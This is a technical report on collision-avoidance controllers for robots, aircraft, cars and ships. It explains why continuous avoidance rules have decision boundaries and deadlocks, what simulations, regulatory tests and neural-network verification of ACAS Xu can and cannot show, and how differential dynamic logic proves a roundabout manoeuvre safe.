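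The line of resting points has no area, so a random start has zero probability of falling exactly on it. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring the line, but not the starts near it. Suppose the robot must be 1 metre off the line within T seconds, perhaps because something is approaching from behind. Every start within e^(−T) metres of the line then fails. This band extends 6.7 millimetres to each side for T = 5 seconds and 0.045 millimetres for T = 10 seconds. If starting offsets were spread evenly over a metre on each side, the robot would miss the deadline in 0.7 per cent of encounters for T = 5 seconds and in about 1 in 22,000 for T = 10 seconds. Real offsets may be less evenly spread, because vehicles that follow the centre of the same lane in opposite directions meet almost head-on.

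Disturbances are a second reason for caution. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) cites a theorem that for every continuous rule of this kind, however small the limit on disturbances, some adverse disturbance within that limit can make the robot settle at starts other than the target. In the worked example, a robot 1 millimetre off the line drifts away at 1 millimetre per second. A push towards the line slightly faster than that drift brings it back, and a robot closer to the line needs a smaller push.

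The push must always oppose the robot's drift. Ordinary random noise does not do this for long and usually knocks the robot off the line, so a simulation with random noise is unlikely to show this failure. A person who keeps stepping to the same side as the robot might cause it, as in the corridor oscillations described earlier. A proof that allows any disturbance up to a given size has to cover this case.

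### Buridan's principle

Continuity has a worse consequence for an aircraft, which cannot stand still behind an obstacle. Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that nothing can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. The principle is named after the ass that starves midway between two bales of hay.

In one of Lamport's examples, a driver stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must either cross or wait. A driver who arrives long before the train will cross, and one who arrives after the train will wait. The car's position when the train comes is a continuous function of the car's arrival time, so for some arrival times in between, the car is on the track. Telling the driver to wait when in doubt does not help, because the driver then has to decide whether there is doubt.

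The aircraft version is similar to the loop argument. An aeroplane flies towards a stationary balloon and must cross the vertical plane in which the balloon floats. If it starts far enough to the left, it passes on the left, and likewise for right, above and below. If the edges of a large rectangle of starting positions satisfy these conditions, the crossing points for those edges form a closed curve round the balloon. As the rectangle shrinks to a single point, the curve shrinks too, and at some stage it has to pass through the balloon. Because the balloon has width, a region of starting positions with non-zero area leads to a collision.

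TCAS appears to be a counterexample, since it switches abruptly from a climb to a descent when the intruder's relative altitude changes sign, and both manoeuvres are safe. Lamport would answer that a physical circuit makes the comparison, and its voltages change continuously. A circuit that reads a changing signal can stay between 0 and 1, which computer designers call the arbiter problem. In a properly designed circuit, the probability that this continues falls exponentially with the time allowed, as it does for the robot, but far faster. If the imbalance in a circuit grows a million times as fast as the robot's offset, a delay of 13.8 seconds becomes 13.8 microseconds, which is short enough for a system that updates once a second.

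So the principle rules out a failure probability of exactly zero but permits a negligible one. It does not imply that failures are common or that any particular decision takes for ever. Lamport points out that no finite experiment could show that a decision takes for ever. For railway crossings, Lamport says only that the probability of failure is very small and that nobody knows whether this means once a year or once in an aeon. A vehicle that can stop can also avoid a collision. A driver who slows down smoothly when heading for a tree need never hit it, although the car may stand in front of it for a long time.

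The argument depends on continuity, which Lamport assumes. He notes that mathematical results justify this assumption for systems whose differential equations meet certain reasonable conditions, and that physicists have generally required continuity of any meaningful theory. For engineers, the rate of growth matters more. A decision in a circuit can be over in microseconds, but one left to the vehicle's own motion can take many seconds.

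### Safety filters and deadlock

Many newer robot controllers leave the decision to the vehicle's motion without their designers having planned it. A *control barrier function* h is positive at safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The controller must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0, so the robot may approach the edge only ever more slowly. A *safety filter* takes the command u_nom that an ordinary controller requests and replaces it with the nearest command that meets this condition:

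$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, use a filter of this form, with one condition for each obstacle.

For the robot in the plane, the filtered velocity is a continuous function of position, so the loop argument applies. The resting point is easy to find. Let the ordinary controller request a velocity of k times the vector from the robot to the target. Directly behind the obstacle, this velocity points straight at the obstacle's centre. The filter reduces it to zero as the robot reaches the edge, and there is no sideways part left to carry the robot round. A robot at a small distance s along the edge from this point keeps the part of the requested velocity that runs along the edge, which gives

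$$\frac{ds}{dt} \approx k \left(\frac{L}{R} - 1\right) s$$

where L is the distance from the resting point to the target and R the radius of curvature of the obstacle's back face.

If R is less than L, the offset grows and the resting point is a saddle. If the back face is flatter, so that R is greater than L, the offset shrinks and a whole region of starts leads to the resting point. A flat wall across the robot's path is the extreme case. The filter prevents a collision from these starts, but the robot never reaches its target. Navigation functions have a similar limit. *Hybrid Feedback for Autonomous Navigation in Environments with Arbitrary Convex Obstacles* (Sawant, Berkane and colleagues, 2021) describes an extension of them to convex obstacles that works only if the obstacles are neither too flat nor too close to the target.

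A count of collisions does not reveal such outcomes. Bhave and Khound simulated a planar aircraft from 288 starts at rest, on maps not used during development. With a hand-designed barrier at its lowest gain, the aircraft never collided, but it reached the goal within 30 seconds in only 88.5 per cent of runs. With a barrier learned by a neural network, it reached the goal in 97.6 per cent of runs, again without a collision. They don't say what happened in the remaining runs, where some aircraft may have stopped at a resting point and others may have been slow.

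Two robots with safety filters can stop each other. Suppose they have to swap places and start by driving straight at each other, and their filters keep them at least a distance d apart. Their relative position behaves like a single robot approaching an obstacle of radius d. When they are d apart, each robot is commanded to move directly towards the other, and the filters cut both velocities to zero, leaving the robots in a *deadlock*. In open space, a small sideways offset grows and eventually frees them, but in a corridor too narrow for two robots to pass, they stay deadlocked whatever their offset.

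With more obstacles or robots, one command has to satisfy several conditions at once, and there may be no command that does. Bhave and Khound assume that one exists for their static obstacles. In 1,152 simulated quadrotor runs, the obstacle conditions conflicted at only one time step. That is encouraging for their maps, which had one to four spheres each, but it is weak evidence about a crowd of moving robots.

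### Remembering the choice

One remedy, which works if there are no errors, is to make the rule discontinuous, so that the robot goes left if it is on or to the left of the line and right otherwise. But if the robot is 1 millimetre off the line and its position sensor is accurate to 5 millimetres, successive readings may put it on alternate sides. The left and right commands then largely cancel out, and the robot keeps moving towards the obstacle.

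The robot therefore has to store its choice. *Hybrid feedback* combines continuous motion with a stored discrete mode that the controller changes only under set conditions. Berkane and colleagues credit an earlier hybrid controller with solving the problem for one obstacle in the plane, and extend the method to several ellipsoidal obstacles in two or more dimensions.

Their controller has three modes. In mode 0 the robot drives straight towards the target. In modes 1 and −1 it moves around the ellipsoidal obstacle towards a different auxiliary point in each mode, keeping a constant distance from the obstacle as measured relative to the ellipsoid's shape. Each of these two modes has a resting point on the opposite side of the obstacle from its auxiliary point. Because the two resting points are in different places, the controller can always use a mode whose resting point is not where the robot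 is.

Cheniouni and colleagues spell out the switching for a single round obstacle. They place two virtual targets close to the real one, one for each avoidance mode. This tilts the line of resting points one way for mode 1 and the other way for mode −1. Each line gets a cone around it, with its tip at the obstacle's centre, and the cones are narrow enough not to overlap. The controller then repeats these steps:

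1. It measures the robot's position.
2. If the robot is in mode 0 and has a clear view of the target, the robot drives straight there.
3. If the robot is in mode 0 and in the obstacle's shadow, the controller selects an avoidance mode whose cone does not contain the robot. If the robot is outside both cones, either mode will do.
4. The controller keeps the selected mode until the robot enters that mode's cone or can see that mode's virtual target, and then returns to mode 0.

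Cheniouni and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the target from every start. In a hysteresis region outside both cones, both avoidance modes work and the robot stays in its current one, so small measurement errors there do not change its direction.

Wang and Tayebi state hysteresis as a general formula. Let V(x, m) be a score for mode m at position x, with lower scores better. The controller switches to the best mode only when

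$$V(x, m) - \min_{m'} V(x, m') \ge \delta$$

V never rises between switches and falls by at least δ at each switch, so the number of switches is finite. With two fixed modes, the difference between their scores must change by at least 2δ after a switch before the controller can switch back.

The reversal penalty in ACAS X works in much the same way, and the TCAS example shows roughly how large such a threshold can be. Suppose the system has advised a climb and the intruder is h feet above the ownship. Ignoring the time already lost, the climb gives 460 − h feet of separation and a descent would give 460 + h. If the system reverses only when this gains at least 120 feet, it keeps the climb until h reaches 60, where the climb still gives the required 400 feet. With a larger threshold, the system would sometimes keep a climb that gave less than 400 feet. The threshold has to be larger than the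 measurement noise but small enough to preserve the safety margin, and in a late encounter there may be no value that satisfies both.

Hybrid feedback has other drawbacks. The robot may take the longer way round because it keeps to an earlier choice, and Cheniouni and colleagues obtain the shortest path only if the initial mode is right. Sawant and colleagues explain that, with several obstacles, an arbitrary choice between clockwise and anticlockwise can also trap the robot in a loop around the target. Berkane and colleagues' guarantee requires the obstacles to be sufficiently far apart. Sawant and colleagues remove this restriction for convex obstacles in two dimensions, provided the robot fits through every gap. Both proofs assume stationary obstacles and a robot that can immediately move in any direction, so neither applies directly to an aircraft with a minimum speed and a limited turn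 rate.

Memory also removes only part of the original sensitivity. If the robot reaches the target from every start on the ring, there must be a point on the ring where the route switches sides, and starts on either side of that point lead round opposite sides of the obstacle. Hybrid feedback removes the starts from which the robot gets stuck but leaves a jump between two manoeuvres, which is worth accepting if both are safe.

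### Chance and priority

A random choice also breaks a tie, provided the vehicle keeps to the result. Sensor noise is no substitute for that choice. Lamport observes that noise makes it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but that if the ball lands there by chance, noise is as likely to keep it up as to topple it. Choosing randomly makes testing harder, because the same starting state can produce different manoeuvres and a tester has to run it many times.

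Two vehicles that both choose at random can also make conflicting choices several times in a row, like the walkers in the three-lane corridor. If two aircraft are 25 seconds from closest approach and each attempt takes five seconds, they have five attempts, and all five fail in 1 encounter in 32. Even a successful last attempt would come too late for the aircraft to move far apart.

A fixed priority, such as the order of transponder addresses in TCAS and ACAS X, avoids such clashes. Katz and colleagues compare this with a scheme in which the aircraft share all measurements and pick the best joint manoeuvre. The joint scheme could find better manoeuvres, but it needs more communication and computing and is difficult to use when measurements are very uncertain. In ACAS X, the leader's message adds a large penalty to the follower's incompatible advisories, which can rule out the manoeuvre the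 follower would otherwise have chosen.

Priority ensures that the two aircraft choose compatible directions, but not that each goes the better way. The leader still uses measured altitudes to choose between climbing and descending, so altimeter errors can make the aircraft cross in altitude, as they did in van Beek's simulations.

Designers could also fix the manoeuvre in advance, for example by always climbing. Lamport notes that a decision made in advance is not subject to the principle but is impractical as a general policy, because a driver will not go to the right of a tree that stands at the right-hand edge of the road. A realistic rule has exceptions, and each exception has a boundary. In the TCAS example, the system could climb unless the intruder is more than 60 feet above. Small errors would then not change the decision in exactly level encounters, but the boundary would have moved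 to 60 feet. A climb there gives 400 feet of separation and a descent gives 520, whereas both gave 460 at the original boundary.

Two intruders can produce a tie that no order of priority between aircraft resolves. The worst-case rule that ACAS X applies to several intruders can be written as

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, \min_i\, Q_i(a)$$

where Q_i(a) is the score of action a against intruder i. In the case described earlier, the intruders are equally far away on opposite sides and the system selects no manoeuvre. Suppose, for illustration, that turning towards an intruder scores −8, turning away from it −1, and flying straight −3 against either. Each turn is towards one of the intruders, so both turns score −8 and flying straight wins. If the left-hand intruder is farther away, so that turning towards it scores −2, the left turn wins. The boundary between the two choices is where that score equals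 −3. If flying straight scored −9 in the symmetrical case, the two turns would tie for best, and the smallest difference between the intruders would settle the direction.

The simplified three-action policy that Katz and colleagues plot also gives no advisory just before an unavoidable collision, when neither climbing nor descending would help. The absence of an advisory can therefore mean that it is better to wait, that flying straight is the best compromise between two intruders, or that it is too late to act.

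## Which starting states do current checks cover, and what can they miss?

Every avoidance rule has starting states near which its manoeuvre changes abruptly or comes late. A check can reveal a failure there only if it covers those states. Engineers may check one starting state, a finite list or a whole set, and "passed" on its own could refer to any of these checks.

### What each kind of check claims

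Let U be the set of unsafe states, which for aircraft are those in which a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs. As before, φ_t(x) is the state that an encounter starting at x has reached after t seconds. The encounter is safe over a period T if it never enters U:

$$\text{Safe}(x):\quad \forall t \in [0,T]:\ \varphi_t(x) \notin U$$

A single simulation or flight from x₁ establishes Safe(x₁). A campaign of N runs establishes

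$$\text{Safe}(x_1) \wedge \text{Safe}(x_2) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{Safe}(x_N)$$

and a proof over an initial set X₀ establishes

$$\forall x \in X_0:\ \text{Safe}(x)$$

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so testing a billion starting states still leaves nearly all of X₀ untested. A single collision disproves the claim that the system avoids collisions from every state in X₀, but no number of successful runs can prove it without a further argument about the untested states between them.

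Safety also depends on sensor errors, pilot delays and the intruder's movements. If w stands for all of these, a run shows only Safe(x₁, w₁), which is safety from one start under one course of events. Van Beek's 10,000 random runs per encounter varied w and kept the starting state x fixed. A campaign with perfect sensors and many starts varies x and keeps w fixed. Neither method covers every combination of x and w.

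### A true claim about one advisory

Much of the work on the ACAS Xu research networks proves open-loop properties, such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, turn". In logical form:

$$\forall s:\ \text{Ahead}(s) \wedge \text{Approaching}(s) \Rightarrow \text{advisory}(s) \ne \text{clear of conflict}$$

This covers a whole set of states rather than a list of simulations, but like any open-loop property, it doesn't cover what the aircraft do next. The version in *Reluplex* applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds, the aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second and meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof is correct, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter in this set ends in an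 NMAC whatever the network advises.

Bak and Tran found one collision in which the intruder starts beyond the networks' range of 60,760 feet. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is slow and the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory, since the "clear of conflict" advisory may leave the ownship free to manoeuvre.

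### Failures between the tested starts

The networks take five continuous inputs. Dividing the range of each into ten cells and running one encounter from the middle of every cell makes 10⁵, or 100,000, runs. That sounds thorough, but the cells are very large compared with the 500-foot collision radius:

| Input | Full range | Width of one of ten cells | Step that moves an aircraft about 500 ft | Cells at that step |
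|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0–60,760 ft | 6,076 ft | 500 ft | 122 |
| Angle to intruder | 360° | 36° | 0.47° | 764 |
| Intruder's relative heading | 360° | 36° | 0.47° | 764 |
| Ownship speed | 100–1,200 ft/s | 110 ft/s | 5 ft/s | 220 |
| Intruder speed | 0–1,200 ft/s | 120 ft/s | 5 ft/s | 240 |

The angle steps are based on a distance of 60,760 feet, and the speed steps are based on 100 seconds of flight. At that distance, a 36-degree cell is 38,000 feet across.

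Most of the 100,000 runs would not begin with a conflict. For a random bearing, the chance that two aircraft flying straight on pass within 500 feet of each other is roughly 159 feet divided by their starting distance, which averages about 1 per cent over the ten distances in the grid. The runs without a conflict test only whether the system turns a harmless encounter into a dangerous one.

The finer steps in the last column would need 3.8 trillion runs, or twelve years at 10,000 runs a second. Even then, a decision boundary could pass between two neighbouring starting states. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) suggests high-resolution testing of the operating domain for some low-complexity systems. This is more realistic for single outputs than for whole encounters, where even five inputs take many runs to cover.

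Random starts avoid the regular gaps of a grid but can still miss rare failures. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, simulated a million encounters for each of eight benchmarks. When they varied all five inputs, 8 encounters in a million ended in a collision. At that rate, 100,000 random starts have a 45 per cent chance of producing no collision. When they fixed the geometry and varied only the two speeds, the rate in one benchmark was about 6,000 in a million. The failures are evidently concentrated in certain geometries, so the result of a short test list depends heavily on whether it includes one of those geometries.

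### Failures outside the initial set

A safety proof can hold for every start in its initial set while a start just outside that set leads to a collision. Bak and Tran proved that a modified version of the system, which rounds the state before running the networks, is safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, it was also safe as long as both aircraft stayed at the same altitude. But when they allowed the aircraft to start with vertical separation and then lose it, they found a collision in the original system, with the ownship flying at 964.1 feet per second and loss of vertical separation initially 75 seconds away. Neither safety result covers this start, because the first requires a slightly higher speed and the second requires equal altitude.

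Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations of encounters in which the aircraft lost vertical separation during the run. In the few collisions that occurred, the ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second, so a tester could easily have wrongly concluded that faster aircraft were safe.

Assumptions about the intruder also limit what a result covers. In the benchmark with 8 collisions in a million, the intruder always flew straight. When Sheikhi and Bak made it turn at a constant rate, the number of collisions rose to between 411 and 599, depending on the turn. Some restriction on the intruder is unavoidable, because an intruder that is faster than the ownship and keeps turning towards it can force a collision. The restriction therefore belongs in the statement of the result, alongside the ranges of distance and speed.

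Initial sets can also be very small. Sheikhi and Bak note that earlier closed-loop work allowed only a few hundred feet of position uncertainty around specific encounters.

### Failures that depend on history

Two encounters can have identical positions, headings and speeds but different previous advisories. Since the previous advisory helps determine which ACAS Xu network is used, a safety result for one previous advisory may not hold for another. For example, the strong-right property that Boniol and colleagues tested on the tables fails after two of the five previous advisories.

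If the aircraft are at the same altitude in every test (τ = 0), the tests use only five of the 45 networks. Running the 100,000-point grid with each combination of previous advisory and τ would take 4.5 million runs, and some of the failures found may start from combinations that never occur in flight, because the system's own outputs determine which advisory precedes which state. Starting every run from clear of conflict avoids this problem but leaves out encounters that begin mid-manoeuvre, for example when a second intruder appears while the ownship is still turning away from the first.

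### Failures that the property does not mention

A check for NMACs passes any encounter in which the aircraft stay far enough apart, even if the system alternates between left and right turns throughout. To find such a pattern, the check has to record the advisories and set a limit on reversals.

In another of Bak and Tran's counterexamples, the intruder is chasing the ownship, which is already moving away from the intruder's straight path. The system turns the ownship back into that path and they collide. The usual measure of risk, which compares the number of NMACs with and without the system over many simulations, can hide such cases. Suppose that 100 encounters would end in an NMAC without the system, and that it prevents 90 of these but causes 5 new ones. The total falls from 100 to 15, which looks like a clear success. A separate property exposes the 5:

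$$\forall x \in X_0:\ \text{Safe}_{\text{off}}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}_{\text{on}}(x)$$

This requires every encounter that would have been safe without the system to stay safe with it. A rule that relies on imperfect sensors may be unable to meet this requirement from every starting state, but the violations still show which starting states the system makes worse.

### A network that had already flown

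Cofer describes demonstrations in which a Boeing neural network planned avoidance manoeuvres for one of two aircraft. The system also had a conventional backup planner in case the network failed, and software that assessed both plans and chose between them. The demonstrations checked a finite list of encounter geometries and, in one case, used a deliberately defective network.

Cofer and two colleagues also analysed the network with Marabou, the successor to the Reluplex verifier. Marabou either proves that a property holds for every input in a given set or returns a counterexample. The network had learned by trial and error in simulation, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of the intruder and a reward for returning to its route. It had eight inputs and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction.

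One check concerned aircraft exactly 2,000 metres apart and flying at the same speed v. The rate at which their distance d changes is

$$\dot d = v\left[\cos(\beta - \psi) - \cos(\beta - \omega\,\Delta t)\right]$$

where β is the angle to the intruder, ψ the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and ωΔt the ownship's turn over the next second, with right turns positive. For an intruder on the right, the distance shrinks when ωΔt is greater than ψ. If the intruder's heading converges with the ownship's by 2 degrees, for example, the ownship must turn at least 2 degrees to the left to stop the distance from shrinking. The analysts considered only relative headings within 3 degrees, where the permitted turn rate can make the difference. They tried a series of bearings from 0 to 180 degrees, and at every one Marabou found a state in which the network chose a turn that broke the 2,000-metre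 minimum.

They also described six situations in which the right response seemed obvious, including a head-on approach and a distant intruder, and Marabou found unexpected outputs in five of them. Cofer reports that the ownship always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres, but could fail to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Another check looked for small input changes that reverse a turn. Near one of five arbitrary states, changing the normalised inputs by 0.02 or less (3.6 degrees for an angle) could turn a strong left turn into a right turn.

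These open-loop results identify states in which the network chooses badly, but they do not show that an encounter from a permitted start would reach those states. The analysts suspect that the training simulations rarely reached the critical states, which would explain why the network had not learned what to do there.

The usual measure of test coverage for aircraft software, the share of code that the tests execute, would not have revealed the problem. Cofer points out that a neural network reaches 100 per cent too easily, because almost any input runs the same code. The draft aviation standard AS6983 instead calls for examining how a network responds between its training points, to small disturbances around them, and near the edge of its operating domain.

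### Approval tests for cars

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, prescribes the starting conditions for tests on a dry, straight, level track. In the tests with another car ahead, these are:

| Car ahead | Speed of the tested car | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Same lane |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Same lane |
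| Braking | 50 or 80 km/h, with both cars initially at the same speed | 12–40 m apart, braking at 0.3–0.5 g |

Other tests place a pedestrian in the car's path by day and at night. The law requires the car to avoid contact at every speed within the prescribed range. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and track tests can check only a finite number of speeds in that range.

The requirement changes at higher speeds. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that systems have to intervene at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. The contact tests with another car only go up to 100 km/h (62 mph), so between 62 and 90 mph the system has to brake but need not prevent the collision, which is close to an open-loop requirement. At a deceleration of 0.9 g, a car needs about 44 metres to stop from 62 mph and 92 metres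 from 90 mph, so success at the lower speed is weak evidence of success at the higher one.

On 24 November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA proposed moving the compliance deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) says that the agency cited preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars struggled at high speeds and in low light. Perez quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands for now. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* makes clear that the extension is a proposed rule, although some headlines describe the deadline as already extended.

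The proposal also clarifies the permitted tolerances in test speed, which can matter for a car that just stops in time at 79 km/h but makes contact at 81. Earlier, an amendment in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the scenario where an obstruction hides a pedestrian crossing the road, which shows that a prescribed starting state can itself be wrong.

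FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between parked cars, but these represent only a small part of what a camera or radar might mistake for an obstacle. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a US trucking magazine, drivers of heavy trucks have reported automatic braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. NHTSA is investigating 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle on certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped in their lane. Trucks of this size fall outside FMVSS 127, so the complaints are not evidence about cars.

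### Standard encounters for ships

Researchers often test ship avoidance systems on the Imazu problem, a set of 22 encounters named after Hayama Imazu. It is a benchmark, not a legal approval test. The ship being tested meets one other ship in 4 cases, two ships in 7 cases and three ships in 11 cases. If no ship manoeuvred, they would all reach the same area at about the same time. The set includes head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, but each case has only one fixed geometry. Researchers choose the scale and speeds to suit their ships.

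Such a list can easily miss a decision boundary in the international collision regulations. A ship approaching another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam is overtaking and must keep clear. If a ship approaches from the right at a bearing of 112 degrees from the ownship's bow, the encounter is a crossing and the ownship must keep clear. At 113 degrees, the other ship is overtaking and must keep clear instead. One crossing test and one overtaking test, both well away from this boundary, do not show how a system behaves close to it.

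Which ship must keep clear also depends on how the encounter began. An overtaking ship must still keep clear even if the bearing later changes to one that would normally indicate a crossing. A system that classifies each new position from scratch can therefore assign the duty wrongly, and a test that begins halfway through the encounter has to specify how it started.

### Why fixed tests are still useful

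Fixed starts make results repeatable. If a new software version fails an encounter that the old one passed, the change in software caused the difference, because the encounter was the same. Fixed starts also let researchers compare systems. Van Beek could tell that one encounter was near a decision boundary for TCAS but not for ACAS Xa because both systems flew it. Sheikhi and Bak propose their benchmarks partly to allow such comparisons, with problems that range from one uncertain input to the full set.

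Regulators also have practical reasons, since each track test takes time and equipment, and a manufacturer needs to know in advance what its cars must do. However, engineers may tune a system to the published test points. Requiring success throughout a range and choosing the test speeds afterwards, as the wording of FMVSS 127 allows, makes such tuning harder and keeps each test repeatable, but it does not cover starts outside the range.

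### Where the permitted set comes from

Permitted starting states have to be defined before anyone can check them. Industry calls the permitted set an *operational design domain*, which corresponds to the operating domain in this report. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts usually define it early in development by specifying a range for each parameter and the relations between parameters, such as how a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. Experts can often state the ranges easily, but it can be almost impossible to write down the relations in advance.

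Christensen and colleagues derive the domain from recorded states instead. Each recorded state x_i gives a new state x an affinity, which is 1 if the two states are identical and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right), \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The matrix Σ_i determines how quickly the affinity falls, and the method calculates it from the spacing of the data. A state belongs to the domain if its combined affinity α(x) reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold on held-out data so that the domain should exclude at most a chosen share of valid states.

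The method was applied to vertical and horizontal research versions of ACAS X, using about 622,000 recorded states for the vertical version and 386,000 for the horizontal. With a permitted exclusion rate of 10 per cent, the threshold for the vertical system was 0.9923. If each nearby recorded state contributes an affinity of 0.6, five of them give a combined value of 0.990, which is below the threshold, while six give 0.996, which is above it.

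The resulting domains contained few wrong states but left out many correct ones. More than 99 per cent of the test states inside them were also inside the known operating domain. But they covered only 59 per cent of the test states in the known domain for the vertical system and 46 per cent for the horizontal one, because the recorded encounters included no states from large parts of it. The 10 per cent limit does not prevent this, because it applies only to new states that resemble the recorded ones.

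A simpler method draws the smallest convex shape around all the data, but that shape also covers any holes in the data. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical system's domain and tested points inside it. The convex shape wrongly accepted 55 per cent of these points, compared with 4 per cent for their method. When they also supplied recorded states from the region as examples to exclude, their method's error rate fell to about 0.6 per cent.

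As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, a domain derived in this way shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that occur in the recordings and leaves out valid ones that do not. Near-collisions are rare in ordinary traffic, so the domain may omit the starting states that matter most for avoidance. Christensen and colleagues therefore intend the method to supplement expert knowledge, and experts can add unrecorded conditions that an avoidance system must handle.

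## How can a manoeuvre be proved safe from every permitted starting state?

A proof can cover infinitely many encounters if it describes the starting state with symbols instead of specific numbers. For example, the rule (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² can be proved for all numbers a and b without testing each pair. Theorem proving for avoidance manoeuvres likewise uses symbols for positions, headings and speeds, and a formula such as "the aircraft are at least p apart" defines the permitted starting states.

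Encounters are harder to reason about than algebraic rules because the vehicles move continuously while the advisories switch at particular moments. Engineers call a system that combines these two kinds of change a *hybrid system*.

### A logic for manoeuvres

The computer scientist André Platzer developed *differential dynamic logic* to prove properties of hybrid systems. It represents an encounter as a short program made of these steps:

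| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value e |
| x := ∗ | Set x to any value |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Follow the differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
| α ; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α∗ | Repeat α any number of times |

Several of these steps leave a choice open. Setting the turn rate to "any value", for example, represents a pilot who may turn however they like. The formula [α]P means that P is true "after all runs" of α, as *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) puts it, so a proof has to hold for every choice. The usual claim about an avoidance manoeuvre is

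$$S(p) \rightarrow [\text{manoeuvre}]\; S(p), \qquad S(p) \equiv \|x-y\|^2 \ge p^2$$

where x and y are the positions of the two aircraft and p is the required separation. Read aloud, it is "safe separation implies that after every run of the manoeuvre separation is still safe". A continuous phase may stop at any moment, so the runs include flights that have only just begun, and the claim covers the whole manoeuvre as well as its end.

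Proving a manoeuvre safe by solving the equations of motion is difficult because the solutions for turning aircraft contain sines and cosines, and no general procedure can decide every statement about such functions. A *differential invariant* is a condition that is true at the start and stays true throughout the motion. One can prove that it stays true from the rates of change alone, without solving the equations.

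Take two aircraft with velocities d and e that turn at the same rate ω, and write v^⊥ for a vector v rotated 90 degrees to the left. Suppose that at the start d − e = ω(x − y)^⊥. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[(d-e) - \omega(x-y)^{\perp}\right] = \omega(d-e)^{\perp} - \omega(d-e)^{\perp} = 0$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|x-y\|^2 = 2(x-y)\cdot(d-e) = 2\omega\,(x-y)\cdot(x-y)^{\perp} = 0$$

The first line shows that the relation between velocities and positions stays true. The second shows that the distance between the aircraft therefore never changes. Neither line contains numerical positions or speeds, so both apply to every starting state that satisfies the relation.

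### The roundabout

In the late 1990s, Claire Tomlin and colleagues proposed a horizontal avoidance manoeuvre that works like a traffic roundabout. In the classical version, both aircraft turn through a fixed angle, typically 90 degrees, when the distance between them falls to a set value. They then fly half a circle in the opposite direction at the same turn rate, and turn through the fixed angle again to resume their original headings.

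Earlier checks had indicated that the manoeuvre works for aircraft on perpendicular paths. In *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking*, Platzer and Clarke (2007) analysed a version with curved flight. They used a model checker, which searches a model's reachable states for safety violations, and concluded that the manoeuvre was unsafe because aircraft on other initial paths could collide.

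A simple example shows how. Two aircraft with equal speeds are on a collision course, start the manoeuvre 14 miles apart and fly half circles with a radius of 10 miles. Both velocities turn at the same rate, so the position of one aircraft relative to the other also follows a half circle. Its radius R is the relative speed divided by the turn rate, which is 20 sin(γ/2) miles for headings that differ by γ. At the end of the half circle, the aircraft are |2R − 14| miles apart:

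| Angle between original headings | R | Separation after the half circle |
|---|---|---|
| 180° (head-on) | 20.0 miles | 26.0 miles |
| 90° | 14.1 miles | 14.3 miles |
| 60° | 10.0 miles | 6.0 miles |
| 41° | 7.0 miles | 0.0 miles |
| 30° | 5.2 miles | 3.6 miles |

With a required separation of five miles, the manoeuvre fails for angles between about 26 and 57 degrees. It would have passed tests limited to head-on and perpendicular encounters.

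Platzer and Clarke's repair was to adapt the turn to the encounter. In the tangential roundabout, the aircraft agree on a centre c and a turn rate ω, and each turns until it flies along a circle around c:

$$d = \omega(x-c)^{\perp}, \qquad e = \omega(y-c)^{\perp}$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d − e = ω(x − y)^⊥, the relation from the two-line example. The aircraft therefore keep the separation they had when they entered the roundabout, which would be 14 miles at every angle in the table.

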